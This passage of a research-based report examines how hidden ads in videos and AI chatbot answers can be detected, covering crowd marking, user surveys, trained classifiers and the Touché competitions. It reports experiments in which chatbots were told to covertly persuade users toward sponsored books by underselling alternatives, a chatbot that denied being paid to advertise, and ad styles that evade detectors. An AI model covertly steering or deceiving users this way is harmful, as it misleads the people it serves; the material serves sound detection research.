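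Classifiers trained on these marks would share a weakness with the Instagram classifiers, because unmarked passages can contain ads that viewers overlooked. A developer might avoid this problem by taking ad-free examples from videos where VIPs have closed a category, an option Instagram lacked. VIPs are supposed to review the entire video before closing a category, and the database lists these closures. The developer would still have to check the reason given for each closure, because VIPs may also close popular videos at release to keep out spam.

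SponsorBlock itself gives software a smaller role. According to its *FAQ*, a neural network called NeuralBlock helps moderators find incorrect sponsor segments on English videos, but as far as the project knows, people made all the segments users see.

### What breaks the method

A mark consists of a start time and an end time, so it works only if the video's timing is the same for every viewer. In June 2024, SponsorBlock announced that YouTube was experimenting with server-side ad injection, which puts YouTube's own ads directly into the video stream. If a sponsored passage runs from 4:00 to 5:00 and YouTube inserts a 30-second ad earlier in the video, the passage shifts to 4:30–5:30. The extension still skips from 4:00 to 5:00, so the viewer misses 30 seconds of the actual video and sees the second half of the sponsorship.

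A single correction for everyone would not fix this, because viewers can get different ads. AWS Elemental's *Server-Side Ad Insertion (SSAI)* describes the standard technique, in which a server builds a separate playlist for each player. SponsorBlock began rejecting submissions from affected browsers to keep wrong times out of its database. Gizmodo reported at the time that the experiment seemed to affect only a few users. A Google spokesperson said that YouTube was improving how it served videos and ads, and that people with ad blockers might have a worse experience.

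Inserted ads also cause problems for transcript-based detectors. Reddy and colleagues found no extraneous content in the transcript at 38.4% of the dips in listening they examined. Many of these dips occurred at the openings of episodes, but others occurred at ads that the platform had inserted into the audio and that were missing from the transcript.

A creator can also make the timestamps inaccurate by editing the video. If an edit changes the video's length, the database hides all its existing segments, according to SponsorBlock's *Removing segments*. VIPs can restore the ones that are still accurate, but someone has to notice and check them.

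Some promotion has no start and end to mark, as when a creator uses a sponsor's product throughout a video or accepts a free trip and films it. Under SponsorBlock's *Guidelines*, contributors should give such a video a full-video label instead of marking it from beginning to end, and should leave the creator's own disclosure unskipped so that viewers know about the possible bias. The label warns viewers but can't remove the influence. ChildSafeAds started from marked intervals, so its data probably contain few promotions of this kind.

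The extension can do nothing about an ad until one of its users watches the video and marks the ad, so ads in videos with small audiences may go unmarked. An ordinary viewer who finds no ad has nothing to submit. Unless a VIP has reviewed it, a video without marks may be either free of ads or unchecked. This makes it hard to measure what share of sponsored passages the crowd finds. Bertaglia and colleagues could not estimate that share from their data, because every video in it already had a mark.

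People also submit false segments. The abuses listed in SponsorBlock's *VIP* include inventing sponsors, hiding passages about politics or religion, and marking absurdly long segments to inflate the contributor's statistics. Users can vote such segments away. VIPs can delete them immediately, and can ban the contributor if a second VIP agrees. Banned contributors still see their own segments, but nobody else does, so they may not realise they are banned.

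These defences also depend on how many people watch the video. A popular video soon gets enough viewers to vote down a false segment, but on an obscure one the segment could stay for a long time. Two people working for a sponsor could also remove an accurate new mark by each downvoting it, provided that nobody had upvoted it and no VIP had locked it.

SponsorBlock works because many people watch the same recording. If one viewer marks a sponsored passage that starts at 4:00, other viewers can skip it at the same point. An AI assistant usually writes a new answer for each user, even when two users ask the same question, so a user who marks three sentences about Verbanda has marked text that probably nobody else will receive. A shared database could still help with finished ads like those in the scheme by Xu and colleagues, because users could report an ad's wording instead of its position.

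## Whether chatbot users notice that they are being sold something

Chatbot users can't mark passages for one another as SponsorBlock's users do, but they could pool reports of hidden promotion in their own conversations. That works only if they notice the promotion, because only one person sees each answer and no other user can catch what that person misses.

### An experiment with sponsored books

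Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers, after publicly registering their predictions. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive afterwards. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books that each participant saw as sponsored. There were five groups:

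- Search placement: a conventional search engine put the sponsored books at the top of each page.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described all books neutrally.
- Open persuasion: the chatbot also had instructions to persuade participants to choose the sponsored books. Participants didn't know this, but the model had no orders to hide it.
- Labelled persuasion: the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
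- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade participants without letting them notice.

The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot user one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b. Persuasion rates did not differ significantly between models within any group.

After choosing a book, participants reported in a survey whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's detection accuracy is the share of the named books that were sponsored, so someone who named four books, three of them sponsored, scored 75%. Anyone who had perceived no bias scored zero. Participants were not penalised for leaving out a sponsored book.

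| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Perceived bias | Accuracy among those who perceived bias | Detection accuracy, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

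Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Using a chatbot instead of a search page made little difference to how often participants picked one, but telling the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled the rate.

Most participants in the persuasion groups scored zero because they noticed nothing. Those who did notice something could usually name the right books, even when the model hid its intent. That last result comes from only 59 people, and the true share who could name the books could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

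Surprisingly, 60% of the people who were warned and saw the labels reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many of them didn't connect the labels to the chatbot's advice. If so, some people in the other groups may also have recognised a sales pitch without calling it bias. But everyone in the survey was asked directly, which doesn't happen in ordinary use, so users probably notice less often on their own than these figures suggest.

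The labels didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose sponsored books either. The estimated drop was 5.7 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise, so a useful effect remains possible. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent did reduce persuasion in conversations about public policy.

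Persuaded participants also had little reason to complain. When they could swap their book for a dollar, 37.6% of the open-persuasion group kept the book, compared with 33.1% of the search group, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups.

The models persuaded users partly by underselling the alternatives. This is hard to notice because a user who reads a lukewarm description of a book can't easily tell that a neutral chatbot would have been warmer. Under open persuasion, the rate at which the models added caveats or discouraging remarks was 55 percentage points higher for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones. The models also wrote 67 more words, on average, about a sponsored book. Caveats about the alternatives and flat descriptions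 of them predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did, although the experiment did not vary these techniques separately.

The experiment covered one kind of cheap product and a single session. It also picked products at random, whereas real advertisers would match them to users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may be better at persuading and concealing.

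### Ads in everyday tasks

People also use chatbots for tasks other than shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) told 179 participants that they were assessing a chatbot's personality. The participants did three assigned tasks, such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter, then one of their own, and then used the chatbot freely for three minutes. Each participant used one of three chatbots, which had no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

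The ad software identified the topic of the conversation and picked one of ten products for that topic. It then instructed the model to mention the product subtly and favourably, include its web address whenever possible, and tailor the pitch to a profile inferred from the user's messages. The model mentioned products almost eight times per conversation on average.

Depending on the ad group, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references and trusted the answers more because of them.

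Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, write that half of the participants shown labelled ads did not notice the advertising language. This figure seems to come from a survey question about the "Sponsored" link, which 29 of the 58 participants in those groups had not noticed. The result is therefore better evidence that people overlook a small label than that they overlook the ads themselves.

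Participants objected most readily when an ad did not fit the task. One found that the chatbot had included the design platform Canva in a cover letter as one of the applicant's hobbies. Roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising. One of them complained that it had denied being paid to advertise, so asking a chatbot is evidently not a reliable way to find out whether it is advertising.

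The ads did not worsen the answers enough to reveal their presence. Tang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on six standard benchmarks with and without the ad instructions. Scores fell on four and rose slightly on two, with the largest drops in coding (2.6 points) and general knowledge (2.4). The 2024 paper reports a loss of roughly 2% on certain benchmarks, while Tang and Shin report 3% to 4% on many tasks. In a further test, GPT-4o as a judge preferred the ad-free answers in every category. Yet participants rated GPT-4o as more helpful and credible with unlabelled ads than without any. That ranking is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people, but it gives no sign that users would detect ads through poorer answers.

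Tang and Shin advise users to look for disclosures, to be suspicious of little-known brands and to watch for abrupt changes of tone. These checks would help users spot clumsy ads, but they would miss a smooth, unlabelled mention that a famous brand had paid for.

### Pooling reports from many users

Users can expose a hidden promotion even if not all of them notice it. If an assistant secretly promoted Verbanda to 10,000 people and they did as well as the concealed-persuasion group, roughly 950 of them could name it. It is unclear whether their reports would stand out from mistaken ones.

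In the placement groups, about 11% of people reported bias although the system had described every book neutrally. Those in the search group who did so named sponsored books little more often than chance. The 11% is only a rough estimate of how common mistakes are, because the system did rank sponsored books first, so some of the reports had a basis, and no group used a system without sponsored books. The rate also depends on the question. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the control group remembered an AI label that nobody had shown them.

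At these rates, a single report of bias is very weak evidence that an answer was promotional. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users receive openly promotional answers. About 22 would report bias, along with about 1,060 of the other 9,900, so only about 2% of the reports would be correct.

Comparing large groups works better. With the usual statistical settings, researchers could distinguish the 22.3% of users who perceive open persuasion from a background rate of 10.7% by surveying about 160 users of each system. Only 14.6% perceive concealed persuasion, so detecting it would take about 1,140 users of each. These numbers assume that every answer is promotional. If only a tenth were, detecting even open persuasion would take nearly 12,000 users of each system. Researchers would also need a comparable assistant known to be free of ads.

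*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a method that uses voluntary reports to find groups a system harms disproportionately, for example among loan applicants. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. On mortgage and vaccine data, it found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had originally revealed them.

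To apply this to advertising, one could treat everyone who was recommended Verbanda as a group. If Verbanda accounts for 30% of recommendations and 60% of complaints, it is overrepresented among complaints by a factor of two. Raw complaint counts would be misleading, because a popular app that the assistant recommends to nearly everyone will receive many mistaken complaints.

Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the rate of harm itself. In terms of advertising, their result becomes

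share of answers that are promotional = (report rate − mistaken report rate) / (true report rate − mistaken report rate)

where the true report rate is the share of people with promotional answers who report them, and the mistaken report rate is the share of people with ordinary answers who do. It is the same correction that Ershov and colleagues applied to their Twitter classifier, with people in place of software. It works only if promotional answers attract more reports than ordinary ones.

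Suppose 13% of Verbanda's group report bias and the mistaken report rate is 10.7%. If the promotion is as noticeable as open persuasion, the formula gives (13 − 10.7) / (22.3 − 10.7), or 20% of answers. If the assistant conceals its intent, the estimate rises to 59%, but it drops to 45% if the mistaken report rate is 11.7%, as in the search group. The denominator could even be zero, because the concealed group in the experiment did not report bias significantly more often than the placement groups. An outsider can't reliably estimate how common the ads are from reports of bias without knowing how well the ads are hidden.

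User reports are more informative when they name a product. Detection accuracy across all participants is roughly the share who correctly name a promoted book. This share was 3.6% under chat placement, 9.5% under concealed persuasion and 17.9% under open persuasion, so even concealed persuasion more than doubled the rate of correct identification compared with chat placement. If an advertiser promotes one product to many people, correct identifications should concentrate on that product, while many mistaken ones should be spread across others. Salvi and colleagues could not test this because their software drew a new set of sponsored books for each participant.

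Targeting would leave fewer users able to identify any one promoted product. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes labelled ads that depend on the topic of the current conversation and not on past chats, although OpenAI had earlier listed past chats as a factor too. If hidden promotion followed the same pattern and 10,000 users were divided evenly among 500 sponsors, each sponsor would reach 20 people. At the concealed group's rate, about two of them could name the product.

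Outsiders also cannot calculate how often users report a recommendation as suspicious. American health authorities can compare reports of side effects with the number of people vaccinated, but only the assistant's operator knows how often it recommended Verbanda. Researchers could estimate that number by asking the assistant many questions themselves, but their test accounts may not receive the same answers as real users. Volunteers could instead install an extension that records every answer they receive, including unremarkable ones, but they would have to share conversations that may concern their health or finances.

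The privacy of chatbot conversations also makes complaints harder to check. A SponsorBlock user can watch the marked passage and vote on it, but someone who reads a complaint about a chatbot has at best a copied transcript, and asking the chatbot the same question may produce a different answer. A competitor could invent complaints about Verbanda, and other users would have no recording to disprove them.

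Users have nevertheless exposed faults in chatbots by comparing experiences. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how people complained online in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Unlike a slightly warmer description of one language app, that fault affected people across many uses and made for funny or alarming screenshots. Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system for collecting reports about a particular AI product, and they knew of none in mainstream use.

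Smaller projects have had some success. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a field study of WeAudit, a tool that lets ordinary users examine AI systems together. Over several weeks, the users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and practitioners considered their reports useful. But no fixed group of users can cover everything that people ask a generative system. Hidden ads are also hard to spot because a good one looks like a helpful answer.

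### What concealment costs the seller

An advertiser can avoid attention by selling less aggressively, but it then sells less. Instructing the chatbot to conceal its persuasion cut the share of participants who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. Compared with chat placement, open persuasion led to about 344 extra sponsored choices per 1,000 users and concealed persuasion to about 138, so concealment removed about 60% of the gain. The two groups were in separate experiments a few weeks apart, so some of the difference could reflect who took part.

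The models concealed their intent largely by toning down the pitch. Under open persuasion, they tied a book to the user's own tastes 65 percentage points more often if it was sponsored, but under concealment the gap was 33 points. They also gave perfunctory descriptions to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 42 points under open persuasion and 8 points under concealment. Differences in technique and style statistically account for more than 90% of the fall in sponsored choices.

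Concealment did not clearly reduce detection per sale. Compared with chat placement, open persuasion produced about 2.4 extra sponsored choices for each extra user who could identify a promoted book, and concealed persuasion produced about 2.3. On these figures, the concealing models were caught less often mainly because they sold less. To match the sales from open persuasion, a seller using concealment would have to approach more people and would be recognised about as often.

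Whether a seller gains from concealing persuasion depends on what happens to sellers who are caught. If Verbanda's maker earned $5 on each extra choice, open persuasion would bring in $1,720 per 1,000 users and concealed persuasion $690, so concealment would be worthwhile only if it saved more than $1,030 per 1,000 users in expected fines and lost customers. With little enforcement, the maker would earn more by selling openly, and more users would notice. Strict enforcement would push it towards concealment, which would make user reports less useful, but fewer users would be persuaded.

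The least noticeable method is to list the sponsored product first and describe every product neutrally. In the chat placement group, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book, slightly above chance, and reports of bias were no more common than in the search group. User reports would be unlikely to expose a seller who was satisfied with that small gain. These trade-offs between sales and detection come from models that followed a short instruction to be subtle. A company that trained a model to maximise sales while avoiding complaints might increase sales further without being detected more often.

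## Classifiers trained on AI answers with inserted ads

A classifier can check every answer a user receives, including those in which the user doesn't notice an ad. To train one, researchers need answers with and without ads, and they have had to make the ads themselves.

### Making the training data

Researchers send questions to AI search engines and save the answers. They then have a language model rewrite some of them to promote a chosen product, and label the rewritten version as an ad and the original as ad-free. Since the two versions share a topic and most of their wording, a classifier has to rely on the inserted text.

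Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, built the Webis Generated Native Ads 2024 dataset this way. They picked ten commercial topics, such as banking and vacations, and collected up to 500 of the most competitive search phrases for each. They sent every phrase twice to YouChat and twice to Microsoft Copilot, and kept only the English answers that were four to twelve sentences long.

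GPT-4 suggested products and brands to advertise, along with qualities to emphasise, and the researchers edited its suggestions into a list of 100 per topic. For each search phrase, GPT-4 shortlisted a few suitable items, and the researchers chose two. GPT-4 then worked each item and its qualities into an answer. The researchers discarded the result if more than one sentence had changed.

Its successor, *Webis Generated Native Ads 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025), is larger and more varied. The figures for it below come from *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025).

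| | 2024 dataset | 2025 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,868 search phrases | 9,062 full questions |
| Source of answers | YouChat, Copilot | Brave, Copilot, Perplexity, You.com |
| Promoted items | GPT-4's suggestions, edited by researchers | 11,613 products and services from real ads on the search engine Startpage |
| Models that inserted the ads | GPT-4 | Six, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen |
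| Original answers | 11,303 | 35,416 |
| Answers with ads | 6,041 | 16,051 |

Touché is a yearly series of competitions, mostly in the automatic analysis of arguments. Its *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* gives an example from the 2025 dataset in which a user asks for an affordable cold brew coffee maker. Brave's answer recommends a compact model by OXO, a "durable and efficient" jar by County Line Kitchen and a "versatile" drip machine by Braun.

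In the version with the ad, the answer continues with three sentences that the dataset marks as the ad. The first asks whether the user would also like cold brew on the go. The other two promote a 750 ml tea bottle by Bird & Blend Tea Co. in a "stylish blue color" and name the company twice.

This ad is easy to spot because it promotes a tea bottle in an answer about coffee makers and appears after the answer has ended. The rest of the answer is labeled ad-free, although it praises three brands by name. It would have the same label if OXO had paid Brave for the top spot.

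### Reading sentences in pairs

Schmidt and colleagues trained two small models, MiniLM and MPNet, to detect the ads. Both are sentence transformers, neural networks that turn text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers added a layer that converts those numbers into a score, then trained each model on pairs of neighbouring sentences.

*Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example. A user searches for the video game *Spider-Man Remastered*, and the answer opens by asking whether they want information about the game. In the original answer, the next sentence describes the game as action-packed. In the version with an ad, the next sentence advertises the adventure in "breathtaking 4K resolution" on a PlayStation 5. The opening question paired with the PlayStation sentence is a positive example,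 and the same question paired with the original second sentence is a negative one. The classifier can therefore use both the promotional wording and how well the second sentence follows from the first.

The researchers put all answers advertising the same item into the same part of the data, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising the brands in the training set. They also asked three general language models to find the ads without any training for the task. These are the results on a test set covering all ten topics:

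| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, trained on the dataset | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MiniLM, trained on the dataset | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Alpaca 7B, prompted | 0.36 | 0.54 |

About 35% of the answers in the dataset contain ads, so a program that flagged every answer would have a precision of about 0.35. Alpaca's precision was barely higher. All three general models date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how well a current LLM judge would do.

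Schmidt and colleagues also trained versions of the classifiers on nine topics and tested them on the tenth. MPNet's recall never fell below 0.93, but its precision dropped to 0.88 on healthcare and 0.84 on vacations. GPT-4's ads apparently read much the same on every topic, but the classifier sometimes mistook ordinary answers on an unfamiliar topic for ads.

When the product had no natural link to the answer, GPT-4 often used a stock phrase, and it introduced 399 ads with "for those who". The classifiers learned to recognize such phrases along with the flattering vocabulary. Nearly all the ads they missed were closely related to the query, such as one for PNC Virtual Wallet in an answer about "pnc online". Advertisers would presumably value such placements because the user is already interested in the brand.

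### False alarms on ordinary answers

Both kinds of model also flagged answers with no inserted ad. For the query "jetbluevacations", MPNet flagged a sentence about how easily travellers can book flights and hotels through JetBlue Vacations. MiniLM flagged a passage about women's shorts that named no brand but promised something for everyone. GPT-4 flagged a plain list of T-shirts that a user had asked for.

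Schmidt and colleagues trace many of these alarms to brands' own websites. When a query names a brand, the search engine may retrieve the company's pages, and the model that writes the answer sometimes reproduces their tone. So an answer can contain advertising language even if the company has no deal with the search engine.

Three annotators labelled 50 supposedly ad-free answers that GPT-4 had flagged and 50 answers whose ads it had missed, without knowing which were which. The majority agreed with GPT-4 that 26 of the 50 supposedly ad-free answers contained advertising. They also recognised 47 of the 50 ads that GPT-4 had missed. If 26 in 50 of all GPT-4's false alarms were counted as correct, its precision would rise from 0.48 to about 0.75.

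Whether flags on text copied from brand websites should count as correct depends on the detector's purpose. Schmidt and colleagues consider such flags correct for an ad blocker, since its users want to avoid promotional language. But a blocker that deleted the flagged sentence would remove some of the information the user had asked for about JetBlue Vacations. For a regulator looking for undisclosed payments, the same flag would be a false positive unless JetBlue had paid.

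The annotators could not settle that question, because they worked from the same text as GPT-4. A better classifier might detect marketing language more reliably, but it still couldn't determine how that language got into the answer.

Some false alarms have even less to do with advertising. Kiesel and colleagues ran a classifier on answers that teams had generated for a parallel competition in writing hard-to-detect ads, and checked samples by hand. The classifier mistook bold type or headings for advertising in 26 of the answers they checked. It also wrongly flagged 13 answers that used the verb "consider" and 8 with very positive vocabulary. AI assistants often use bold type and headings, so a browser extension that made this mistake would quickly annoy its users.

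### The Touché competition

The 2025 competition tested whether detectors trained on the 2024 dataset would work on ads made in a different way. The organisers gave teams the 2024 dataset for development, then scored their systems on 6,748 answers from the new dataset, 2,055 of which contained ads. Four teams submitted 12 runs, each containing one system's predictions, and the organisers added four baselines.

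The table shows the six best runs, the other JU-NLP detector discussed below, and a program that flags every answer. DeBERTa and RoBERTa are language models similar to BERT. The last column, derived from the published scores, shows what precision would be if only 1% of answers contained ads.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP, DeBERTa | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.773 | 0.08 |
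| Git Gud, DeBERTa-large | 0.983 | 0.473 | 0.639 | 0.57 |
| TeamCMU, DeBERTa | 0.945 | 0.479 | 0.636 | 0.28 |
| Git Gud, RoBERTa-large | 0.985 | 0.460 | 0.627 | 0.60 |
| Organisers, MiniLM | 0.728 | 0.482 | 0.580 | 0.06 |
| Pirate Passau, MPNet | 0.399 | 0.917 | 0.556 | 0.02 |
| JU-NLP, MPNet | 0.977 | 0.346 | 0.511 | 0.49 |
| Flag every answer | 0.305 | 1.000 | 0.467 | 0.01 |

Several detectors with a precision above 0.94 missed more than half of the ads. Six of the 16 runs scored lower than a program that flags everything. One of these runs gave Llama 3.1, a general language model, four labelled answers as examples each time. It flagged two of the 6,748 answers, one of them wrongly.

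The winning team, JU-NLP from Jadavpur University in Kolkata, describes its two detectors in *IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). One is a version of MPNet that reads only the answer. The other, which won, is a version of DeBERTa that receives the user's query and the answer, followed by a question asking whether the answer contains an advertisement. Seeing the query could help a model detect an ad for something the user didn't ask about, such as a tea bottle when the user wants a coffee maker. But the two detectors also differ in their underlying model and training, so the results don't show how much the query helped.

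The paper's abstract gives near-perfect F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 for detection, while its results table gives 0.773 and 0.511. Dutta and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower scores match the official Touché results, and the higher ones presumably come from held-out answers in the 2024 dataset.

### Why the scores fell

The clearest comparison is the organisers' MiniLM baseline, which follows Schmidt and colleagues' design and uses the same training data. Its precision fell from 0.99 on the 2024 test set to 0.73 on the new one, and its recall fell from 0.91 to 0.48.

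The new ads weren't inherently hard to detect. Kiesel and colleagues trained another small model, ModernBERT, on the training part of the 2025 dataset, and it reached 95.3% precision and 97.9% recall on the same 6,748 answers. ModernBERT is newer than MiniLM, which may account for part of the improvement. However, the competing teams had used several models larger than MiniLM, and most of their detectors still missed many ads. ModernBERT probably did better mainly because it was trained on ads made the same way as those in the test.

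That process had changed in several ways since 2024. The products came from real advertisers, and six models wrote the ads instead of one. An ad could run over several sentences, as in the coffee answer, whereas the 2024 researchers had discarded every such case. The original answers responded to full questions, and some came from different search engines. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell which one hurt the classifiers most.

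Leaving a topic out of training had barely reduced recall in the earlier study, but changing how the ads were made nearly halved MiniLM's recall. The detectors had apparently learned how GPT-4 inserts ads under one set of instructions, and only part of what they learned applied to other ads.

During development, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *TeamCMU at Touché*, found that a simple classifier reached about 98% accuracy on held-out 2024 data, which they took as a sign that the insertion method left easily detectable patterns. They added ads written by other models with different prompts. They also had GPT-4o write both subtle promotions and neutral descriptions of real products, so that the classifier would not treat every mention of a product as an ad. In their own tests, the extra data made the classifier much better at detecting ads from their own ad-writing system, but on the Touché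 test it still found only 47.9% of the ads. More varied training data is evidently not enough if the new examples differ from the ads the classifier is used to detect.

### Choosing a detector for real traffic

JU-NLP won because its detector balanced precision and recall on a test set in which 30% of the answers had ads. On real traffic where only 1% of answers had ads, about 8% of its flags would be correct. Git Gud's DeBERTa detector, which came second, would find fewer ads, but more than half of its flags would be correct. Even for ModernBERT, which had much better scores, only about 32% of flags would be correct.

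These estimates assume that detectors flag ad-free answers as often in ordinary use as in the test. The rate may be lower in ordinary use, because most of the test questions had a commercial subject and an answer about algebra, for example, is less likely to resemble an ad. The rate would drop less for a user who often asks for product recommendations.

A developer can also trade precision for recall by changing the score threshold above which a detector flags text as an ad. The organisers submitted the same simple word-based classifier with three thresholds. Going from the lowest to the highest cut recall from 97% to 26% but raised precision only from 31% to 37%. Changing the threshold helps little when a classifier gives ads and ordinary answers similar scores.

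### The 2026 edition

Touché ran the task again in 2026 and presented it at the CLEF conference in Jena in September. This time, teams could classify whole answers, mark the exact position of the ads or rewrite answers without them. Human annotators and an LLM judge were to rate the rewritten answers for fluency, relevance and correctness. Touché's programme lists papers by two teams, one on detecting ads and one that covers removing them.

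Teams could train on the published parts of the 2025 dataset, and the organisers planned to test them on an unpublished part in the same format. This setup is closer to ModernBERT's than to the one the 2025 competitors faced, so a high score in 2026 would be weaker evidence than one in 2025 that a detector can detect ads made in a new way.

Removing an ad also requires text that can be cut out. Touché's model solution for the coffee question removes the mention of the tea bottle and keeps the recommendations for OXO, County Line Kitchen and Braun, which is correct by the dataset's labels. But if a payment had determined which three coffee makers appeared, its effect would remain in full.

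### Ads that nobody paid for

The two datasets contain 22,092 answers with ads, and no advertiser paid for any of them. The brands in the 2024 dataset started as suggestions from GPT-4. The companies in the 2025 dataset had advertised on Startpage but had no part in the passages that language models later wrote about their products. A classifier trained on these data therefore has no examples from which to learn how payment changes an answer.

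The positive examples may also be easier to recognise than real ads. A search engine wrote the original answer and a separate model added the promotion, so a classifier could partly be detecting the change of writer. Researchers could check this by having the model that added the ads insert a neutral sentence of similar length into other answers, then counting how often the classifier flags those answers. Kim and colleagues used similar text, neutral product descriptions, for training but did not report how often their detector flagged it. In the segment auctions described earlier, one model could write both the ad and the surrounding answer, so there would be no change of writer to detect.

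The negative examples are uncertain for a different reason. The researchers treat every original answer as ad-free, but they could not inspect the search engines' instructions or commercial agreements. If a search engine had secretly favoured a partner in some answers, those answers would have been labelled ad-free and would have trained the classifier to label similar ones the same way. There is no evidence that this happened, but the datasets are not enough to rule it out. The Instagram researchers faced a similar problem when they treated every untagged post as unsponsored.

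If a payment only makes an assistant recommend Verbanda more often, training a classifier on more inserted ads wouldn't help it detect the payment, because paid and unpaid recommendations read alike. A developer could make the classifier flag every favourable mention of a product, but it would then also flag honest answers to people who asked for a recommendation.

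## What happens when advertisers adapt to the detector

The detectors in the Touché competition missed many ads that came from an unfamiliar process, even though nobody had written those ads to fool them. An advertiser, or a platform that writes ads for its advertisers, could try to fool a detector. If it knows only roughly how detectors work, it can drop the stock phrases and flattering adjectives, but it won't know whether that is enough. With access to the detector itself, it can test every draft and publish the ones with the lowest ad scores.

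### Changing the style without seeing the detector

Heineking and colleagues simulated an advertiser who changes style to avoid detection, using two distinctions from marketing research. An overt ad is written to attract attention, for example with glowing vocabulary or by filling much of the answer, while a covert ad mentions the product as one option among several. A rational appeal lists features such as price or battery life, while an emotional appeal evokes a feeling, such as nostalgia or, in insurance advertising, fear. Combining the two distinctions gives four styles, shown here in invented ads for Verbanda.

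| | Rational | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | Verbanda is the best choice, with ten-minute lessons, full offline use and a lower price than its rivals. | Imagine the baker's smile when you order in perfect Portuguese. Verbanda makes that moment yours! |
| Covert | For the flight, you could use a phrasebook, a podcast or an app with offline lessons, such as Verbanda. | Chatting with neighbours is half the joy of Lisbon, and a few evenings with Verbanda make it less daunting. |

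The researchers trained seven classifiers on the published part of the 2025 Webis dataset, as the developer of an ad blocker might. Their reference test set has 6,220 answers from the same dataset, 1,904 of them with ads. To build new test sets, they had language models insert new ads for the same products into the same original answers. Two groups of models each did this in all four styles, which gave eight test sets. One group largely matched the models behind the original dataset, and the other contained newer ones such as GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. For a ninth set, the newer models followed the dataset's original instructions. All nine sets kept the same 4,316 ad-free answers as the reference set.

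The researchers revised their instructions to get rid of recurring phrases, but they don't describe using any detector's scores to do so.

Three of the classifiers read sentences in pairs, like those of Schmidt and colleagues. Two others label every token separately. The last two, a random forest and a support-vector machine (SVM), are light enough to run on cheap devices. The random forest combines many decision trees that check which words a sentence contains, while the SVM classifies sentences by the average of their word vectors. The table shows recall on the reference set and on the newer models' text in each of the four styles. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

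| Classifier | Reference | Overt-emotional | Overt-rational | Covert-emotional | Covert-rational | Ad-free answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 62.7% | 1.0% |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 94.9% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 0.3% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 80.8% | 1.6% |
| BERT, tokens | 98.3% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
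| ModernBERT, tokens | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% | 5.3% |
| SVM | 81.2% | 72.4% | 62.7% | 55.2% | 50.8% | 40% |

Covert-rational ads from newer models cut MPNet's recall from 92.6% to 59.2%. Most of that drop came from the change in style. MPNet detected 65.1% of the covert-rational ads written by older models, compared with 89.7% of the ads newer models wrote under the original instructions. The random forest's recall fell with each change, to 46.1% with the new style alone and 72.1% with the newer models alone.

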